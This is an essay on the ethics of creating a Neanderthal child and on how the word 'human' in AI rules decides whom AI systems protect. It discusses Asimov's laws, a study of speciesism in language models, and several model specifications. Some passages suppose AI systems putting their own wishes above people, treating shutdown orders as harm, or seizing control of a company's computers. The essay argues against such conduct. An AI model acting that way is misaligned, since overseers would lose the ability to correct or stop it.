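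The main argument for creating a Neanderthal child is the knowledge scientists might gain. Synthesising and assembling a whole Neanderthal genome would teach them a lot about genetics, but they could learn much of this without creating a child. The Conversation doubts that the child's behaviour would reveal much about Neanderthals. An alien who cloned a human and never spoke to it might conclude that humans have no language, and nobody knows what a Neanderthal child would need from her surroundings. The archaeologist Rebecca Wragg Sykes compares the project to rebuilding an ancient musical instrument, which would not reveal what songs people played on it.

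UnHerd suggests that people might see the project as making amends if our ancestors caused the Neanderthals' extinction. But the Neanderthals who suffered are dead, and the benefit would go to someone they never knew. The new child would also bear most of the risk, which makes it odd to call the project compensation.

Lack of consent is a common objection to creating a Neanderthal. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief science officer, said in 2024 that she did not know how anyone could get informed consent from a Neanderthal who did not yet exist. Greely replies to this kind of argument that no baby consents to being born. He is right that lack of consent alone cannot make creating someone wrong. But it is still a good reason not to plan a child's whole life as a research project, because she could not refuse until she was much older.

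Safety is a stronger objection. Jennifer Raff, a biological anthropologist at the University of Kansas, points out that natural selection may have removed many Neanderthal genes from our ancestors because they were harmful in combination with modern human ones. Putting them back could have unforeseeable effects. A surrogate's body might reject the fetus, and many pregnancies might fail before one succeeded. The Conversation adds that some babies could die soon after birth or live with serious illness. Volunteers could accept the risks to their own bodies, but not on behalf of these children.

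Even a healthy Neanderthal child might be very lonely. She would have no older Neanderthals to learn from and would grow up under constant public attention. Her carers could hide her origins only by isolating her, and if they told her, she would know she was the only living Neanderthal. Raff fears that people might keep Neanderthals in zoos, and Greely has no confidence that humans would treat them well.

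Creating this child arguably need not harm her, since a lonely life may be worth living and she could not have had any other. But people who deliberately start a life are responsible for the conditions they start it in. Prospective parents who planned to raise a baby among scientists, with no chance of an ordinary home, would deserve criticism even if the child was later glad to be alive.

The UnHerd writer thinks the worst problem is that recreated Neanderthals would blur the line between humans and animals. Their makers would have chosen their genes, so they would be a class of people who existed for others' purposes. This worry about makers' power is serious and also applies to uplifted animals. The blurred line is a problem only for a society that gives humans rights because they are human. Such a society could change its rule, which seems fairer than preventing the birth of anyone who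 would challenge it.

Riley nevertheless concludes that the best way to respect the rights of a Neanderthal or a human–chimpanzee hybrid would be not to create one. A being that never exists has no rights to respect, so her conclusion makes more sense as a warning that people who expect to violate a child's rights should not create the child. Streiffer made a similar argument about animals with enhanced minds.

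Greely knows of no law specifically against making Neanderthals, but bans on genetic modification for human reproduction should cover Joan, because her makers would start with a human cell. OpenGlobalRights' *The right to design babies?* reported in 2019 that more than 40 countries ban such modification, as does the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention. A rich person could still set up a laboratory in a country without a relevant ban.

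The bioethicist Arthur Caplan wants governments to act before anyone tries to bring back an extinct hominin. *Should scientists be allowed to bring distant human ancestors back to life?* (Caplan, 2025) calls for an international body that would hold public debates, assess the risks, set standards to protect surrogates and punish unauthorised attempts. Caplan also wants investors to be liable for any harm and experts to advise on the welfare of the beings created. Those are good safeguards, but the rules should also make any child born despite them a legal person from birth, whatever her species. Otherwise, the people who illegally created her might argue in court that she had no rights.

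## The word "human" in rules written for AI systems, from 1942 to 2026

A court hearing the case of a child like Ruth could weigh evidence and revise its definition of a human. But an AI system may apply a bad definition thousands of times before anyone notices, so its developers need to consider the definition beforehand. A *value specification* is a written or learned statement of whose interests an AI system should respect and how. It can favour humans because a rule names them, because the designers consult only human wishes, or because the system has learned human habits of judgement.

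### Asimov's First Law

The American writer Isaac Asimov introduced the best-known rules for robots in his 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing, but Asimov did not define "human being". The Second Law requires robots to obey human beings unless obeying would break the First, and the Third requires them to protect themselves unless doing so would break either of the others.

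In Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of Solaria have taught their robots that only someone with a Solarian accent is human. The robots can therefore kill visitors from other planets without breaking the First Law. They accept one visitor as human because she grew up on Solaria and can still speak with the accent.

An accent is quick to check, as the shape of a baby's face was in Locke's day, but it has no bearing on what someone loses by being killed. A defender of the First Law could call the Solarians' redefinition of "human" sabotage, and no wording, including "person" or "sentient", is safe from people who can redefine its terms. But the Solarians did not have to change the Law itself, so an inspector would have had to test whom the robots treated as human, as well as read their rules, to find the problem.

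Asimov had already imagined the opposite mistake in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974). A company asks two robots to work out which humans most deserve obedience. The robots ignore differences of body, judge by ability, and conclude that they are the human beings who best qualify. If they have the minds of persons, they may be right that nobody should destroy them on a whim, but it is alarming that they also put their own wishes above everyone else's. Asimov's laws use the same term, "human being", for those a robot must protect and those it must obey, so a robot that counts someone as a human being must do both.

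### Whose wishes to consult

To avoid writing a fixed list of rules, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a powerful AI should act on what humankind would want under better conditions. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion website he founded, illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for box B.

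Yudkowsky's AI would do the same for all of humanity. It would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster and had characters closer to the ones they wish they had, then act on the wishes that converged. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the reason for not using people's present wishes: people are often confused, biased and self-destructive.

According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky thought the essay obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. Human values might never converge, and he wrote that attempting the task with ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". *Positive Alignment* drops the assumption of a single endpoint and expects many actors to pursue different goals, but those goals are still human.

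Even if the method worked, the designers would have to decide whose minds to include in the prediction. A baby has no opinion about the future of the world, so the AI would have to predict what the baby would think as an adult. The designers would then need a reason not to predict what a chimpanzee would think if it had a better mind. The chimpanzee would need uplift to develop such a mind, but McMahan's example of the dog suggests that needing outside help should not determine who counts.

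In *Taking into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), the philosopher Adrià Moret proposed that AI systems directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds people may create. A superintelligent AI could affect enormous numbers of these beings, so it would be risky to let their treatment depend on how much humans turned out to care about them.

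Yudkowsky addressed this in a mailing-list post, writing that the extrapolated humankind "may choose to change its dynamic". If wiser humans would care about mice and aliens, they could rewrite the procedure to include them. The advantage is that today's designers, who may be wrong about which beings are sentient, would not have to settle the matter permanently. But the procedure gives animals no protection in their own right. They would be like the newborns in Warren's postscript, who are safe largely because other people happen to want them.

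Moret's proposal also needs a rule for how much each being counts. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues put the number of animals killed each year at more than 70 billion farm animals and over 100 billion farmed fish. There are about eight billion people. If every sentient being had an equal vote, humans would be a small minority in decisions about schools and courts, which fish do not understand.

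The case for counting animals' interests is much stronger than the case for giving animals a vote. A fish that knew more and thought faster would hardly be the same fish, so its imagined opinions are a poor guide to what is good for the real one. But designers can know that suffocating is bad for a fish without knowing its opinions.

### What language models have learned

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and developers usually train them further on human judgements of their answers. A model can learn to favour humans this way even if nobody writes a rule about it. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' preferences depend on a being's species or on its mental capacity.

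The researchers gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had already used with people, and asked each question 50 times. In one set, two boats are sinking and the model can save the passengers of only one. Saving one human instead of *x* dogs scores log₂(2*x*), which is 1 for one dog, 2 for two, about 4.3 for ten and about 7.6 for a hundred. These scores add up to 14.97 for always saving the human. American adults averaged 9.89 and children 0.24. The models averaged between 13.41 and 14.97, so they nearly always saved the human, even when the other boat held a hundred dogs.

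In another set, a human and a chimpanzee have the same fatal illness, and there is medicine for only one. The researchers stated each patient's cognitive capacity and held the capacity to suffer constant. On the answer scale, 1 meant definitely saving the human, 4 meant that both choices were equally right, and 7 meant definitely saving the chimpanzee. The human averages come from *Humans first*.

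| Cognitive capacity | People's average | The seven models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1.72 | 4.00 for all seven |
| Both low | 2.08 | 4.00 for all seven |
| Human high, chimpanzee low | 2.05 | 1.00 to 1.72 for six; 4.00 for Llama 4 Maverick |
| Human low, chimpanzee high | 2.65 | 5.86 to 7.00 for five; 4.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick |

People always favoured the human. The models showed no preference when capacities were equal, and most would save a chimpanzee over a less capable human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models' choices depend on capacity, and that the models save humans from sinking boats because they treat humans as more capable by default.

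But the models may simply give weight to whatever a question emphasises. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test whether a plainly irrelevant feature would have the same effect. They also assume that the models' training data included these published dilemmas. Seven models each answered 4 on all 50 attempts, which looks more like a learned answer than a difficult judgement. Developers have since released newer models, which may answer differently.

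The results are only partly good news for opponents of speciesism, because the models also favoured some humans over others. When both patients were human, people leaned only slightly towards the one with the higher capacity, by 0.76 points from the middle of the scale. Six of the seven models leaned that way by 1.6 to 3 points. A hospital that used such a model to allocate treatment might put patients with cognitive disabilities last.

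The researchers also collected 1,003 statements that they considered speciesist, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket, and showed them to 17 models. On average the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. The second figure is a failure only if such statements are wrong, which many people deny. The models classified statements about fur as wrong much more often than statements about meat (49 per cent against 28).

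In a further test, four models had to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They complied with 59 per cent of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95 per cent of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. The models seem to have learned this distinction from Western eating habits, since neither humanity nor intelligence explains why they treated dogs so much better than pigs. Deleting the word "human" from a written rule would not remove it.

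### What the current documents require

Companies also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, including care for the people it deals with and for "humanity as a whole". During the current period of AI development, it gives the highest general priority to not undermining "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee" AI.

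The same document contains a distinction that Asimov's laws lack. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf Claude should act, and separates them from "those whose interests Claude should give weight to", such as third parties in a conversation. The definition does not limit the second group to humans.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes an earlier version built around a five-level chain of command, somewhat like Asimov's ranked laws. The red-line principles in the *Model Spec* (2025) began with the statement that "Human safety and human rights are paramount" to OpenAI's mission.

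OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Two of them, faithfulness to human intent and human agency, name humans. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement while remaining "faithful to human intent and oversight". Another value, care, has a wider scope. It includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could cover animals, though a reader might equally assume that it means people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

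The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its stated objective includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. But the full text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also mentions "non-human welfare" among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for risks.

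The code gives non-human welfare a minor place and leaves it out of the four risks that every signatory has to assess. Those risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code mentions only humans when it deals with control, defining loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

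### One clause and four beings

Suppose an AI system plans experiments for a research company, and one of its rules is "do not seriously harm humans". A customer asks it for an experiment that would kill the subject. The subject might be Ruth, the cloned Neanderthal, as a newborn; a mouse whose cortex is mostly human cells; Ada, the uplifted chimpanzee; or an alien with a mind like an adult human's. The table shows whom the rule would protect under different wordings.

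| The rule protects | Ruth | The mouse | Ada | The alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Depends on the species concept | No | No | No |
| Persons | Not yet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentient beings | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if it can feel |
| Any being, weighted by probability | Almost fully | Very slightly | Almost fully | According to the evidence |

With the original wording, the system would refuse to kill Ruth if it had learned its biology from Coyne, but might agree if it had learned it from Stringer. The rule also wouldn't stop it from killing Ada or the alien. Another rule might still protect them, but this one leaves them out for a bad reason. The rule could also be too broad, because a system that took "human" to mean "made of human cells" might protect the mouse, or a dish of human tissue that can't feel anything.

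Changing "humans" to "persons" protects Ada and the alien, and would protect Ruth once she was old enough to know she had a future. But it leaves out newborn babies and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, who are much more likely than any alien to need protection from a real AI system. It also doesn't protect the mouse from pain.

"Person" also has a legal meaning. The European code refers to "a natural or legal person" when it defines an independent assessor. A system that read the word in this legal sense might refuse to bankrupt a company but agree to kill Ada. If it read the word as philosophers do, it might reason much as Asimov's two robots did, decide that it was itself a person, and treat an order to shut it down as serious harm.

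A rule could also protect sentient beings. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, defines a sentient being as one with *valenced* experiences, which feel good or bad. He assumes *sentientism*, the view that a being matters morally for its own sake if and only if it is sentient. This wording protects Ruth from birth, along with almost all disabled humans, but not someone who has permanently lost consciousness. An alien that could reason but felt neither pleasure nor pain would also be unprotected, even if it objected to being killed.

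This wording also allows no degrees of protection, so it would forbid killing an ordinary mouse as firmly as killing a child. A system that followed it could not help with most animal research, pest control or farming. Some supporters of animal rights would welcome that, but most people would not accept it from a rule about serious harm. The system would also have to decide whether the mouse with human cells is conscious, which neuroscientists cannot yet do.

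One way to handle this uncertainty is to multiply each being's moral status by the probability that it has that status. Suppose a human has a status of 1, a mouse that can feel has 0.01, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the mouse with human cells can feel anything. Its weight is then 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. The rule now gives the mouse some consideration without treating it as a child. Ada and Ruth get almost full weight because they very probably are, or will become, persons.

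If the system adds up the weights, it should kill a human to save 334 of these mice, because 334 × 0.003 is slightly more than 1. The problem is worse for things that are easy to copy. If each copy of a computer program had a one-in-a-million chance of full moral status, ten million copies would have a combined weight of 10 and outweigh nine people. Someone who wanted a different answer could also change one of the estimates, and nobody could prove the new figure wrong.

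McClelland thinks there is a clear duty to protect an AI's welfare if it is sentient or sufficiently likely to be, which does not require any such sum. He uses probability to decide when precautions are due, and this does not by itself permit anyone to sacrifice one being for many that are unlikely to be sentient. His position needs a threshold, and a being just below it may go unprotected, but a mistake about a precaution is usually easier to correct than a killing.

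### The case for keeping "human"

The original wording looks better after these attempts. For almost every decision an AI system makes today, everyone agrees about who is human. Ruth, Ada and the alien are imaginary, and nobody classifies the real mice as human. People who disagree about religion, abortion and the minds of fish can still agree that an AI system should not kill people. A rule about all sentient beings would impose one side of a moral dispute on everyone who uses the system.

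"Human" is also hard to reinterpret. If a rule protected "persons", someone could try to persuade a system to harm a baby by quoting Tooley's published argument that newborns are not persons. Under the original wording, they would have to persuade it that the baby was not human. This matters because people often try to talk AI systems out of their rules. Askell and colleagues think that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate and make the most sense where mistakes would be very serious.

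The word also protects humans whatever their abilities, a considerable advantage because the tested models strongly favoured the more capable patient. It also keeps people in charge. A system allowed to decide for itself which beings count as persons could conclude, as some of Williams's aliens did, that a wiser species or machine should make the final decision about humanity.

These are good reasons to name humans in a rule, but they do not show that the rule should name only humans. A system can follow one clear rule that protects every human and another that protects Ada, and the second does not make the first any vaguer. Clear rules can also go wrong in cases nobody foresaw, as Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* acknowledges, and all four beings are such cases.

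### Who is protected and who decides

The worry about keeping people in charge concerns who gives an AI system its instructions, and the worry about Ada concerns whom the system may harm. One word does not have to settle both. Children have rights but do not vote, and a doctor has duties to an unconscious patient who cannot give orders. The constitution's distinction between principals and those whose interests count works in the same way. The company in the example could replace its clause with these rules:

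- Do not seriously harm any human, or any other being that is probably a person.
- Do not cause needless suffering to any being that has a realistic chance of being able to feel.
- If there is serious doubt whether a being belongs under the first rule, protect it as if it does until the responsible people have decided.
- Take instructions only from people with the authority to give them, and do not resist when they stop or correct the system.

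The system would then refuse to kill Ada or the alien, because both are probably persons. It would refuse to kill Ruth whichever biologist it believed, because a dispute about her species calls for provisional protection. It could plan an experiment on the mouse but would have to limit the animal's pain. Humans with severe disabilities would have full protection without passing any test. None of this would allow Ada, the alien or the system itself to take control of the company's computers.

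The rules still contain vague words, such as "probably" and "needless", so people would have to supply examples and check how the system applied those words. A system trained on human writing might well give less weight to a pig's suffering than to a dog's. Tests like those in *Speciesism in AI* would help find such biases if researchers varied the wording and described the same animal in several ways.

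A more serious objection is that the people in charge may want to do something terrible. If the company's owner orders Ada's death, the first rule requires the system to refuse, but the last rule prevents it from locking the owner out of the laboratory. Askell and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that accepting oversight "does not mean blind obedience". The owner might find someone else to kill Ada, so the rules sometimes allow a wrong that the system could have prevented. But a system that could seize control whenever it believed a person was in danger might also do so when it was mistaken, or when it believed that it was the person in danger.

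OpenAI gives another reason for leaving such decisions to people. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument is persuasive about who should decide, but a company that tells its models to protect humans and leaves out everyone else has also made a moral choice.

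Ada could also fairly complain that she has no part in making the rules, though she understands them as well as her keeper does. People in charge have often excluded others from decisions, saying they would look after them, and have then looked after them badly. This is a good reason for legislators to give a being like Ada a vote, or a seat on the body that oversees the system. They could do so without rewriting the rules that protect her. The system should not make that change itself, because it would then be choosing who has authority over it.
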